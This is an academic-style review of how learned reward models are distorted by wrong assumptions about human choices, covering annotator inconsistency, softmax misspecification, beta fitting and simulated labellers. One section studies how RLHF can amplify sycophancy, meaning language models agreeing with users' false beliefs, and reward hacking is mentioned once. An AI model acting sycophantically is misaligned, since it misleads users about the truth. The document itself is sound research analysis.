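Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

The paper's appendix supports smaller effects than the reported 13.2 points and 18.6%. The 13.2 points are the difference between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points if the halves are equal in size. To test the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt. Drawing only from the consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and drawing only from the other half flipped 11. The 18.6% seems to combine these two sets of flips.

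The measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / average variance of random sets of that person's ratings

with random sets of the same size as the theme. A ratio near 1 is supposed to mean that the person's ratings within the theme are no more orderly than a random selection. But Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful. Suppose a theme contains five requests of increasing harm, and a careful annotator rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Someone who assigned the same five scores in random order would have exactly the same variance, and therefore the same ratio. An annotator who gave all five a 90 would seem the most consistent of the three.

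This may also explain why less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a bias towards permissiveness. Someone who rates everything in a theme close to 100 has almost no variance there. The flipped verdicts are also less surprising because 84% of the prompts came from the middle of the intended harm range, where a modest shift in ratings can change the majority. Filtering shows that the choice of annotators affects the labels, but not that the excluded annotators lacked preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

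They also tried to predict inconsistency from annotators' age, education, politics, psychological traits and other characteristics, but these explained little or none of it. In PluriHarms, the theme accounted for more than four times as much variation as the annotator did. This would fit Converse's finding that stability depends on the topic, but it could also mean that some themes contain a wider range of prompts. Either way, developers can't solve the problem by excluding certain kinds of people.

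Repeating questions would be a more direct way to check whether answers express a stable preference. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between each original and its repeat. Repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget.

### When an unstable answer still counts

A defender of the softmax rule can reply that people can have preferences without having fixed opinions. Someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts weakly prefers A, and softmax represents this with a reward gap of 1.1 at β = 1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reply when the person weighs legitimate considerations differently on different occasions.

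The reply fails when the answer depends on something irrelevant, such as the wording of the question. Suppose a labeller always picks A under one wording and always picks B under another. If three quarters of the questions use the first wording, the labeller picks A 75% of the time, but only because of the mix of wordings in the questionnaire. Reversing the proportions would reverse the apparent preference. To find out whether answers depend on wording, an experimenter has to vary the wording and record it with each answer.

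Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people's judgements are probably stable when replies clearly differ in quality. Choosing between two concrete replies, one of which ignores the user's instructions, is much easier than answering a survey question about the proper role of government. They are mainly concerned about judgements on matters such as harm, political neutrality and emotional support.

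### Estimating who is reliable

Several methods from 2026 deal with inconsistent answers by estimating how far to trust them. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) suppose that each comparison has a hidden true preference: A, B or a tie. Each annotator has a table giving the probability of each answer for each possible true preference. The method alternates between estimating the true preferences from the tables and the tables from the true preferences until the estimates stop changing.

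Suppose two annotators who are right 90% of the time pick A, and three who are right 55% of the time pick B. If we ignore ties and assume A and B were equally likely to be right beforehand, the odds are about 44 to 1 in favour of A, even though most annotators picked B. The method then gives contested comparisons less weight in training, but never less than half the maximum weight.

Huang and colleagues state their assumption: "A latent true preference exists." They add that this preference is a statistical summary and need not be the single correct answer. But the method measures reliability by agreement with that summary. A consistent minority with different values can therefore look unreliable, and someone with no opinion who picks the longer reply can look reliable if most others do the same.

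*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers users who mark single replies as good or bad. It assumes that each mark gives the user's true preference unless it has been flipped, with a probability that varies from reply to reply. The marks alone aren't enough to determine these probabilities, so the method also needs a small set of trusted labels, for example from experts.

Pan and colleagues give an example that compares a practical reply with an empathetic one. They call both replies reasonable and say that neither quality always matters more, but they still treat a vote for empathy as a possible error if the "true preference" favours practical help. When there is no settled preference, trusted labels can't be used to find one, and using them only makes the experts' way of settling the question the standard for everyone else.

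### Motives that no single number captures

Someone can also have stable values that don't produce a ranking. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a materially secure country without political freedom. A person may care deeply about both freedom and security and still be unable to say which option is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, in which the person prefers neither option but the two are not equally good.

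A preferential gap differs from indifference in how people respond to small improvements. If someone is indifferent between two countries, a slightly higher salary in one should lead them to choose it. Under softmax with β = 1, an improvement worth 0.1 raises the probability of choosing that country from 50% to 52.5%, and a larger β makes the effect stronger. Someone with a preferential gap may be just as torn after the improvement.

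Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options separately by each value, then weighs the values against each other as far as possible, and finally decides. The second stage depends on context and can leave some options unranked, whereas a softmax model with a single reward assumes that it always ranks every option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that reward functions are useful, compact approximations for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value off against another.

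They reject preferences altogether as the target for AI systems with a broader role. They think such a system should instead follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. This goes further than Ghafouri and colleagues, who mainly want developers to measure preferences better. Measurement would still be a problem, because somebody has to ask people which standards they accept and whether a given reply meets them, and the wording of those questions could affect the answers too.

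### A simulated labeller always has a preference

A softmax labeller cannot reproduce these failures, because its program contains a reward for every option before anyone asks a question. Setting β to 0 makes its answers random, but on every topic at once, and the reward function remains the standard for scoring the agent. Metz and colleagues simulated ratings and comparisons from the same reward function, so any conflict could come only from added noise or rounding. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students, by contrast, contradicted themselves in a consistent direction.

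An experimenter could program a simulated user to answer at random on some topics, or to change its answer with the wording of the question. But those topics would then have no true reward to score the agent against. The experimenter could only check whether the learner identifies them as topics with no stable preference to learn.

The objection is much weaker for simulated robots. People who prefer a walking robot to one lying on its back will probably give the same answer next month, however the question is worded. The objection is strongest when labellers judge contested or unfamiliar matters. In those cases, a softmax labeller is easier to learn from than people are, even if its error rate matches theirs.

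## How far a wrong choice model distorts the learned reward

Even when people have a settled reward function, a learner that wrongly assumes softmax will misread some of their choices. Mathematical results on how wrong the learned reward can then be mostly concern demonstrations rather than comparisons. Some guarantee small errors and others rule out any guarantee, largely because they use different definitions of a small mistake in the choice model and a large error in the reward.

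### Two theorems with opposite messages

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures the difference between how a person acts and how the learner assumes the person acts, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of action probabilities. The learner picks the reward function that makes the recorded actions most probable under its assumed model.

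Their first theorem applies to any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of recorded actions. However small a divergence we allow between the assumed model and a person's actual choices, there is a possible person who stays within that limit but whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible.

In one example, someone chooses a position between 0 and 1, and the reward depends on an unknown number θ. Low positions give more reward when θ is near 0, and high positions give more when θ is near 1. The person chooses 1, so a softmax learner's estimate of θ is near 1. But suppose people with a θ near 0 greatly overrate a tiny interval around position 1. If the interval is narrow enough, this hardly changes their behaviour overall, yet it makes them the most likely people to choose exactly 1. The true θ may then be near 0.

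This can happen only if the quirk falls exactly on the recorded action. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and think it is unlikely in practice. Nearly all further choices by the same person would be unaffected by the quirk and would correct the mistake.

Their second theorem gives a guarantee:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The divergence is averaged over the situations the person encounters, so improving the model of the person lowers the limit on the error in proportion. The theorem requires both the real and the assumed behaviour to be "strongly log-concave" in the reward parameters. This means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against a parameter, bends downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. The curve can therefore have only one peak, so once raising the parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further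 can't make the action more likely again.

Ordinary behaviour can break this condition. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up from the centre is best if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who goes up could have a θ of 2 or 8, and a small error in the choice model might change which value the learner infers.

The guarantee can also be too loose to use. For people who are more short-sighted than the learner assumes, Hong and colleagues limit the divergence itself:

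KL divergence ≤ 2 × actions × largest reward × |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

where γ and γ′ are the real and assumed discounts. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discounts of 0.98 and 0.97, the limit is 500. A model could give a person's typical action a probability of practically zero and still satisfy it.

The experiments are therefore more informative than the formula. In three small grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about later rewards. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the divergence. The same happened in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the learner had to infer the position of a landing pad from attempts to land on it.

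Hong and colleagues also collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. They trained a network to imitate these players and treated it as the true human. The learner's model was a mixture of this network and a near-perfect pilot, and the inferred position became more accurate as the network's share grew. This result is encouraging, but the test was quite easy. The learner had only one number to infer, and its model improved by moving directly towards the correct model of the human, which nobody could arrange with a real person.

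### Opposite rankings from nearly identical behaviour

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They object to measuring error by the squared distance between reward functions. Multiplying a reward function by 100 produces a large distance without changing how it ranks behaviours, while 0.01R and −0.01R are close together but rank behaviours in opposite order. Their own measure ignores differences that never affect the ranking and rescales what is left to a standard size, so the distance is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for opposite ones.

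By this measure, a softmax learner tolerates a departure from softmax exactly when the person's behaviour is what softmax would produce for some nearby reward function. A small departure does not guarantee this. With two options and β = 1, for example, a softmax chooser picks A 50.5% of the time if A is better by 0.02, and 49.5% of the time if it is worse by 0.02. A bias of one percentage point can therefore reverse the learned ranking.

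This is less serious than it appears, because someone who is nearly indifferent usually loses little if the learner gets their preference backwards. The measure doesn't reflect this, since it gives people who hardly care the same weight as people who care a great deal.

The result about discounting is harder to dismiss. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, there is no guarantee against a large error in the learned reward. Suppose the true reward function gives a reward of 990 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted penalty is 990, so the two cancel and the room makes no difference. With a discount factor of 0.98, the discounted penalty is only 980, which leaves a net reward of 10 for entering. A person with the second discount factor will go out of their way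 to enter, and a learner that assumes the first will infer that the room itself is valuable.

The example needs huge rewards that almost cancel out. Hong and colleagues exclude such extreme cases by limiting the size of rewards. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but the set must contain the true reward function, which is difficult to ensure.

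A wrong β, by contrast, does no harm in this theory, because it only rescales the learned reward and leaves the ranking of behaviours the same. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already shown this.

### When irrational behaviour reveals more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight kinds of irrational behaviour, including softmax noise, short-sightedness and excessive optimism. In small random worlds, seven of the eight had at least one setting that taught a learner more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did, provided the learner knew the kind and degree of irrationality and saw enough behaviour.

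One of their examples uses a five-by-five grid of slippery ice with a hole and two rewards. The larger reward is worth 4, and the learner must infer whether the smaller one is worth 1 or 0. A rational person walks around the hole to the larger reward in either case, so watching this person reveals nothing about the smaller one. A short-sighted person who plans only five steps ahead heads for the smaller reward if it is worth 1. A learner that accounts for the short-sightedness can therefore tell the two cases apart.

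Short-sightedness helps here because the nearby reward is the unknown one. If the larger, more distant reward were unknown instead, the choices of someone who couldn't see that far ahead would reveal nothing about it.

Suppose instead that the learner wrongly assumes softmax. For simplicity, ignore distances and slipping, let each reward be a whole number from 0 to 4, and give all 25 combinations the same initial probability of 4%. The true combination is 4 for the far reward and 1 for the near one. The person plans only four steps ahead, so they see only the near reward and go to it. With β = 10, the value that Chan and colleagues used in other tests, the learner becomes 80% certain that the near reward is the larger one. It does worse than if it had ignored the demonstration, because the probability of the true combination falls from 4% to less than one in a hundred trillion.

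Chan and colleagues found the same thing in their random worlds and in a simulation of driving. The harm from wrongly assuming softmax was much larger than the differences between one kind of irrationality and another. In a motorway-merging task with four possible reward functions, they varied how far ahead the driver planned and gave the learner the correct planning horizon:

| Steps planned ahead | Average loss | Typical probability given to the true reward (geometric mean) |
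|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

With four candidate reward functions, 25% accuracy is no better than guessing. The most far-sighted driver merged similarly under all four. The less far-sighted drivers sometimes drove off the road to overtake, but only if they cared enough about speed.

The learner can benefit from an imperfect model of human irrationality. In many of the random worlds, knowing the kind of irrationality but not its degree was much better than assuming softmax. Even mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another did less harm than assuming softmax. All this evidence comes from simulated people with one irrationality each, though, and real people presumably have several.

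### Fitting β

A less ambitious remedy is to keep the softmax rule and estimate β for each person and each kind of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested this on demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops (where a person halts a robot part-way). They first gave the person a known reward function to pursue and found the β that made the resulting choices most probable. The learner then used this β to infer an unknown reward function from the person's choices.

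When simulated people made many mistakes, fitting β gave much better results than using a default of 1. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the learner knows that the rewards of A and B differ by 1 but has no idea which is higher. Each answer multiplies the odds in favor of the chosen option by exp(β), so one wrong answer makes the learner 52% sure of the wrong option if β = 0.1 and 99.995% sure if β = 10.

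This result is compatible with the theorem that a wrong β is harmless, because the theorem applies when the learner knows the person's action probabilities exactly and the reward's scale is free to vary. Ghosal and colleagues' learner saw only five responses and chose among reward functions on a fixed scale. In that situation, β determines how much weight each response gets.

They also simulated three systematic biases. Fitting β helped with short-sightedness and with a tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment. It did not help with optimism, the tendency to overestimate the chance of good outcomes. Extreme optimists did not behave like a softmax chooser under any of the reward functions tested. The best β also varied between reward functions, so a value fitted on one worked poorly for others.

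When a softmax model fits behaviour well, the learner can still miss the true reward. Softmax could closely reproduce the behaviour of extremely short-sighted people with almost any reward function, so the learner couldn't tell which was the true one. Even where fitting helped, a learner that knew the actual bias often did far better.

In the ice grid, lowering β reduces the damage from the misleading demonstration but doesn't eliminate it. The learner gives the demonstration less weight, but still updates in the wrong direction. The true combination starts with a probability of 4%. After the demonstration, that falls to one in a hundred trillion when β is 10, 0.4% when β is 1, and 3.4% when β is 0.1.

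Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. For each reward function, the experimenters fitted β to that person's responses on the other four. Fitting β this way improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request, because a learner with the default β kept choosing demonstrations, which people couldn't give well.

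Jeon and colleagues advised starting with demonstrations, based on simulated people who made no errors. But in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, comparisons were more informative for people who make many mistakes, even with the same β for both types of feedback. A comparison can leave out the many uninformative options that someone giving a demonstration might choose by mistake.

Seven people is a very small sample, and the method only works if people can adopt a reward function they have just been given. Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to estimate β without that step.

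### Options the person never considered

The short-sighted walker on the ice could also be described as a rational person who didn't know that the larger reward was an option. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. In its example, a shopper notices only an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that thinks the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices. But the purchase is no evidence of which packet the shopper would prefer.

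Some of these errors cancel out on average when the person would choose the same thing from either of two sets of options and the learner is equally likely to mistake either set for the other, because the loss from one mistake equals the gain from the opposite one. The worst errors occurred when the person's set lacked the best option and the person's set and the one the learner assumed each contained options missing from the other. The learner may then take the person's choice for the worst one available and learn the opposite of the true reward.

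In one simulation, the person assumed that every route had to end at the marked goal. The best route avoided some lava but never reached the goal, so the person demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot inferred that the person had deliberately rejected the safer route, and it performed badly.

Freedman and colleagues tested only demonstrations. Comparisons largely avoid the problem, although a labeller who looks away during one clip creates a milder version of it.

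### People who are still learning

All these models assume that a person's habits stay the same while the learner watches, but someone trying out a streaming service may still be discovering which films they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* what an observer can infer from such a person without seeing the rewards the person receives.

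The first case is a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss compared with the best fixed choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can identify the best action by assuming it is the person's most recent one, but isn't guaranteed to learn anything more. For example, someone who always picks the same film might dislike all the others or enjoy them just as much, and more observations won't show which.

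The second model is a person whose choices follow softmax at every moment, using estimates of the rewards that become accurate over time. The observer can then recover the whole reward function from the overall choice frequencies, p:

R(a) = (1/β) × [ln p(a) − average of ln p over all actions]

The formula sets the average reward to zero, so its estimates show only the gaps between rewards. If a person experiments at first, the estimated gaps are too small, but the error shrinks as the person makes more choices. Suppose three films have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, β is 1, and the person picks at random 100 times before choosing according to the softmax model with the true rewards. Both true gaps, between the first and second films and between the second and third, are 1. Ignoring sampling error, the estimated gaps are 0.91 and 0.80 after 1,000 choices in total, and about 0.99 and 0.98 after 10,000.

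The guarantee is weaker when people rarely choose some of the options, because a small error in a tiny frequency is a large error in its logarithm. The observer also has to know β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that a person can be perfectly Boltzmann-rational only by estimating the value of every action perfectly, so the model doesn't really describe limited reasoning.

Comparisons would ease the first of these difficulties, because an experimenter can ask a viewer to choose between their second and third favourite films, a choice the viewer may never make otherwise.

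### From demonstrations to comparisons

Hong and colleagues' guarantee also holds for comparisons, and with unlimited data only the learner's model has to satisfy the condition, whatever the person does. The learner's average loss is lowest at the reward it infers. If the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least c, the loss at the true reward exceeds this minimum by at least c/2 times the squared error. It also exceeds the minimum by at most the KL divergence. Together, these bounds give the same formula as before.

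For a single pair with β = 1, the Bradley-Terry model satisfies the condition as long as the reward gap is limited. The rate c is P(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability at the largest gap allowed. The guarantee weakens quickly as larger gaps are allowed, because c falls from 0.20 for gaps of up to 1 to 0.018 for gaps of up to 4. Suppose a labeller follows softmax but answers at random 10% of the time, and the learner ignores these lapses. The learner infers a gap of 0.89 when the true gap is 1, and 2.65 when it is 4, so the errors are 0.11 and 1.35. The guarantee allows errors of up to 0.12 and 2.1, which is close to the actual error for the small gap but permits a large error for the large one.

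The problem with discounting is also milder for comparisons if people judge clips by their summed reward. A clip can show somebody entering the room and end before they leave, so the answers would show the payment of 990 and the later charge separately. If people judge by regret instead, the payment and the charge still cancel.

With comparisons, a learner can also get the ranking right while assuming the wrong choice curve. Suppose the experimenter draws both options at random from a fixed mix, collects unlimited answers, and lets the reward model give each option its own score. At the best fit, each option's predicted win rate against the mix equals its actual win rate. The predicted win rate rises with the score by the same formula for every option, so the scores rank the options by how often they win. Lapses, Gaussian noise and random flips don't change this ranking, because better options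 still have higher win rates. A labeller who judges every clip by its last few steps changes the ranking, because clips with good endings win too often.

When labellers disagree, the ranking can also depend on which pairs they compare, because the score fitted to their pooled comparisons depends partly on how the experimenter sampled the pairs (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

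*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a more pessimistic result about how much data is needed. When the experimenter picks pairs at random, even the slightest departure from the Bradley-Terry model raises the number of comparisons needed from the order of n log n to n², where n is the number of options. For 1,000 options, ignoring constants, that is roughly 7,000 comparisons versus a million. But this is a worst case, in which an adversary can choose a different error for every pair. The number also grows as the departure gets smaller, so it probably reflects the difficulty of estimating the errors themselves more than the difficulty of producing a usable ranking.

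### A reversed average

A learned reward can rank single options correctly and still be wrong about which group of options is better on average. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study language models that agree with users' false beliefs. They show that light training on a learned reward makes a model agree more often if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than correcting ones. They then construct a case in which fitting the Bradley-Terry model reverses which kind of reply has the higher average reward.

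In the example, replies a and b agree with the user, and c and d correct the user. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the reply on the left beats the one at the top.

| Reply | Share of replies | Beats a | Beats b | Beats c | Beats d | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (agrees) | 10% | – | 49.1 | 41.4 | 12.6 | −0.274 |
| b (agrees) | 50% | 50.9 | – | 35.6 | 98.0 | 0.024 |
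| c (corrects) | 30% | 58.6 | 64.4 | – | 5.6 | 0.145 |
| d (corrects) | 10% | 87.4 | 2.0 | 94.4 | – | −0.281 |

To measure what people prefer, Shapira and colleagues convert each percentage into the reward gap that would produce it under softmax, then average the gaps over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting reply. The average favours agreement by 0.32, mainly because b, an agreeing reply, beats d, a correcting one, 98% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 3.9. The fitted rewards instead favour correction by 0.07, because no set of four rewards can reproduce all the percentages, and the best fit makes the gap between b and d much smaller than 3.9.

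The fitted model isn't obviously the one that's wrong here. Agreeing replies win only 48.4% of these mixed comparisons, so by a simple count people slightly prefer corrections. The preferences are also circular, since b usually beats d, d usually beats c, and c usually beats b. Anyone with a consistent ranking can have at most two of these three preferences, so in any population of such people the three percentages add up to no more than 200. Here they add up to 257. Disagreement between such people can't produce this pattern, and the evidence that individuals have circular preferences is disputed. The example proves that a reversal is possible without showing that it is likely.

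Ordinary lapses can cause a reversal too. Suppose half of all replies correct the user and have a reward of 0. Of the agreeing replies, 90% are pleasant, with a reward of 0.85, and 10% are dangerous, with a reward of −9.2. Agreeing is then worse than correcting by 0.16 on average. Suppose also that labellers follow softmax with β = 1 but answer at random 10% of the time. The dangerous replies then win about 5% of their comparisons with corrections instead of almost none. The Bradley-Terry fit still ranks them last, but gives them a reward of −2.65 instead of −9.2, which makes agreeing seem better than correcting by 0.4 on average.

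Shapira and colleagues give a condition under which the sign is safe. If all the probabilities for mixed pairs, real and fitted, lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted ones are wrong by ε on average, then

fitted average gap ≥ average gap implied by people's choices − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

If the probabilities are between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, the last term is 0.22. An average preference for agreement is then enough to guarantee the sign if it equates to agreement winning about 56% of the time. The lapse example easily satisfies the condition because the model fits the recorded choices well. The condition protects against a poor fit to those choices, but in this example the choices themselves don't accurately reflect what people want.

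## What simulated noise tells a learner that a real person's noise may not

A learner that assumes the softmax rule estimates the gap in reward between two options from how often a labeller picks the worse one. The more frequent the mistakes, the smaller the estimated gap. This works for a softmax labeller because, with β fixed, the error rate depends only on the gap. A person's error rate may also depend on other things, and the learner can then get the size of the gap wrong even when it ranks the options correctly.

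### How mistakes reveal the size of a gap

Take three options, A, B and C. One person's rewards for them are 0, 1 and 3, and another's are 0, 2 and 3, so both people rank the options in the same order. With β = 1, their choices still differ:

| Choice | Softmax, rewards 0, 1, 3 | Softmax, rewards 0, 2, 3 | Oracle, either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 73% | 88% | 100% |
| C over B | 88% | 73% | 100% |
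| C over A | 95% | 95% | 100% |

A learner cannot distinguish the two sets of rewards using an oracle's answers, however many it collects. With softmax labellers, about 20 answers on each of the first two pairs will typically make the correct set 20 times as likely as the other.

The difference matters when the learner has to decide whether to take a risk. An even chance of A or C is worth 1.5 on average under both sets. That is better than getting B for certain if B is worth 1, but worse if B is worth 2.

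Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. With unlimited softmax comparisons and a known β, a learner can determine the reward of every step that is possible in the task. From noiseless comparisons, it can mostly infer only the order, which isn't enough to find the best behaviour when chance affects the results. Skalse and colleagues warn that their result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. For example, if an oracle's answers are flipped 10% of the time, B beats A 90% of the time under both sets of rewards, so the learner can't infer anything about the gap from the mistakes.

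A softmax labeller can be too accurate to be useful. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) simulated 21 labellers with β between 0 and 4 and let the learner decide which one to ask. The learner did clearly better when it chose the labeller whose answer was expected to reduce its error most than when it always asked the one with the highest β. By Fisher information, a standard measure of precision, the best labeller for measuring the gap in reward between two options is one who picks the better option about 92% of the time. For a gap of 3, that labeller has a β of 0.8, and each of their answers is about 500 times as informative about the size of the gap as one from a labeller with a β of 4.

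An experimenter could also measure gaps without relying on mistakes, by asking an oracle to choose between B and a gamble on A or C and adjusting the odds after each answer. Each answer halves the range of possible values for B, so ten answers locate B to within a thousandth of the distance from A to C. To use this method with people, the experimenter must assume that they judge gambles by average reward.

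### What preferences reveal without noise

Knox and colleagues used identifiability to compare preference models based on summed reward with those based on regret. They call a preference model identifiable if the learner is sure to find a reward function with the same optimal policies (best ways to behave) as the true one. The definition assumes generous conditions: the labeller follows the model exactly, the learner assumes that same model and can consider any reward function, and the data contain every possible pair of segments of a given length, each compared infinitely often.

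Noiseless preferences based on summed reward may not be enough to identify which action is better on average. In one example, a safe action earns 0, and a risky action has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The risky action is better on average. If the prize were 9, the safe action would be better, but an oracle would still rank winning above safety and safety above losing.

The same problem can arise without chance. Suppose quitting a task carries a penalty of 10 and finishing it takes two steps. Finishing is better if the penalty for each step is 4, and quitting is better if it is 6. An oracle that compares single steps prefers a step towards finishing in both cases, because its comparison doesn't include the total penalty for finishing.

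Regret preferences are identifiable with or without noise, as long as the labeller picks the segment with less regret more than half the time and is evenly split when the two are equal. This is because optimal segments have zero regret and all others have more, so the top-ranked segments show which actions are best. In the gambling example, a regret labeller prefers the risky action when the prize is 11, even in a segment where the gamble loses, and prefers the safe action when the prize is 9, even to a winning gamble.

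This requires people to judge the decision and ignore luck. The guarantee also covers only the task in which the learner collected the preferences. Without noise, regret preferences are the same whether the prize is 11 or 12, but if the chance of winning fell to 47%, the gamble would be worth taking only for the prize of 12.

Softmax noise lets a learner, in principle, tell the prize of 9 from the prize of 11. With β = 1, a labeller wrongly prefers safety to winning about once in 8,100 answers if the prize is 9, and once in 60,000 if it is 11. An experimenter would need tens of thousands of answers to see the difference, and a person's misclicks would hide it if they happened even once in a thousand answers. Knox and colleagues call relying on noise this precisely structured "an undesirable crutch", since the noise usually stands for human error.

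Even with noise, a learner can't detect a constant added to the reward for every step if it sees only comparisons of summed reward between equally long segments. That constant can reverse the best behaviour, since changing the reward for each step before a goal from −1 to +1 means the agent should never reach the goal instead of hurrying to it. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the labeller compare segments of different lengths, including empty ones. When segments are only one step long, as in much language-model training, the learner also can't infer how much the person discounts later rewards.

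### Close options and hidden differences

People may find a comparison hard because the options are nearly equal, or because an important difference is hard to notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, calls these cases "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". A fluent answer with a subtle factual error is an example of the second. Xing's model, which is motivated by rational inattention, gives each pair its own β:

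log odds of A over B = η_AB + β_AB(R_A − R_B)

Here η_AB is a default tendency, such as a habit of choosing the first answer, and β_AB measures how well the person notices the difference between A and B.

The person with rewards of 0, 2 and 3 for A, B and C might find A and B hard to tell apart, with a β of 0.5, and B and C easy, with a β of 2. For A and C, β is 1. With no default tendencies, this person picks B over A 73% of the time, C over B 88% of the time and C over A 95% of the time. A softmax labeller with β = 1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 3 would choose at exactly the same rates. A softmax learner will therefore take the gamble, although the person would be better off with B. More answers won't correct this mistake, and checking whether the odds multiply won't reveal it, because these odds multiply as softmax predicts.

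Xing proves that this ambiguity is general. If β can differ between pairs and there are no default tendencies, any rewards that agree with the majority choice on every pair can explain the data, so a learner can infer nothing certain about the size of the gaps from the mistakes. If default tendencies can also vary freely between pairs, any rewards at all can explain the data. A learner can measure gaps only by assuming something about attention, usually that it never varies.

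The Bradley-Terry model can even get the order wrong. In another of Xing's examples, A is best, B is second and C is last. People pick A over B 60% of the time, and A over C just as often, but they pick B over C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. The majority is right about every pair, yet if each pair is compared equally often, the model ranks B first because B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins only 60%.

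Xing also examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The odds failed to multiply as a single reward function requires, by more than chance would explain. Xing presents this as the pattern that varying attention predicts. But the votes come from many people asking different questions, and disagreement between them could produce the same pattern. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a single softmax chooser than for varying attention.

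### What "β = 1" means

A softmax labeller's choice probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the reward gap. With β = 1, a labeller picks the better of two 50-step segments 73% of the time if that segment earns 0.02 more reward per step. Multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't change the task or the best behaviour, but the same labeller then picks the better segment 99.995% of the time.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) varies the noise through a temperature, which is 1/β. If a labeller gets a pair right 90% of the time, doubling the temperature lowers that to 75%. The paper's method did as well at a temperature of 1.1 as at 1, but worse at 2. A temperature of 1.1 is a very mild test, since it lowers 90% only to 88%.

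The differences between benchmarks are much larger. Lee and colleagues set β to 1 in all of B-Pref's tasks, which include simulated walkers and tasks from the robot-arm benchmark *Meta-World* (2019). According to *Meta-World+* (2025), Meta-World has had two sets of reward functions. For picking up and placing an object, the reward per step peaked at around 1,200 in the original set and peaks at 10 in the later one. The table shows how often a labeller with β = 1 would pick the better segment if its advantage at each step were 1% of the highest reward.

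| Task | Highest reward per step | Steps in a segment | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 1 | 50 | 62% |
| Robot arm, later rewards | 10 | 25 | 92% |
| Robot arm, original rewards | about 1,200 | 25 | practically 100% |

Simulated labellers for text have the same problem. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) applies the softmax rule, with a default β of 1, to scores from an existing reward model. Without knowing the scale of those scores, a reader can't work out from β how often the simulated labellers err. The average error rate would be more informative.

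Choices alone can't separate β from the scale of the rewards, but they can show how two labellers compare. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) uses the formula

β = ln(P / (1 − P)) / reward gap

where P is the probability of picking the better option. If one labeller picks B over A 73% of the time and another does so 88% of the time, the second has twice the β, whatever the gap is. This assumes that both have the same reward function.

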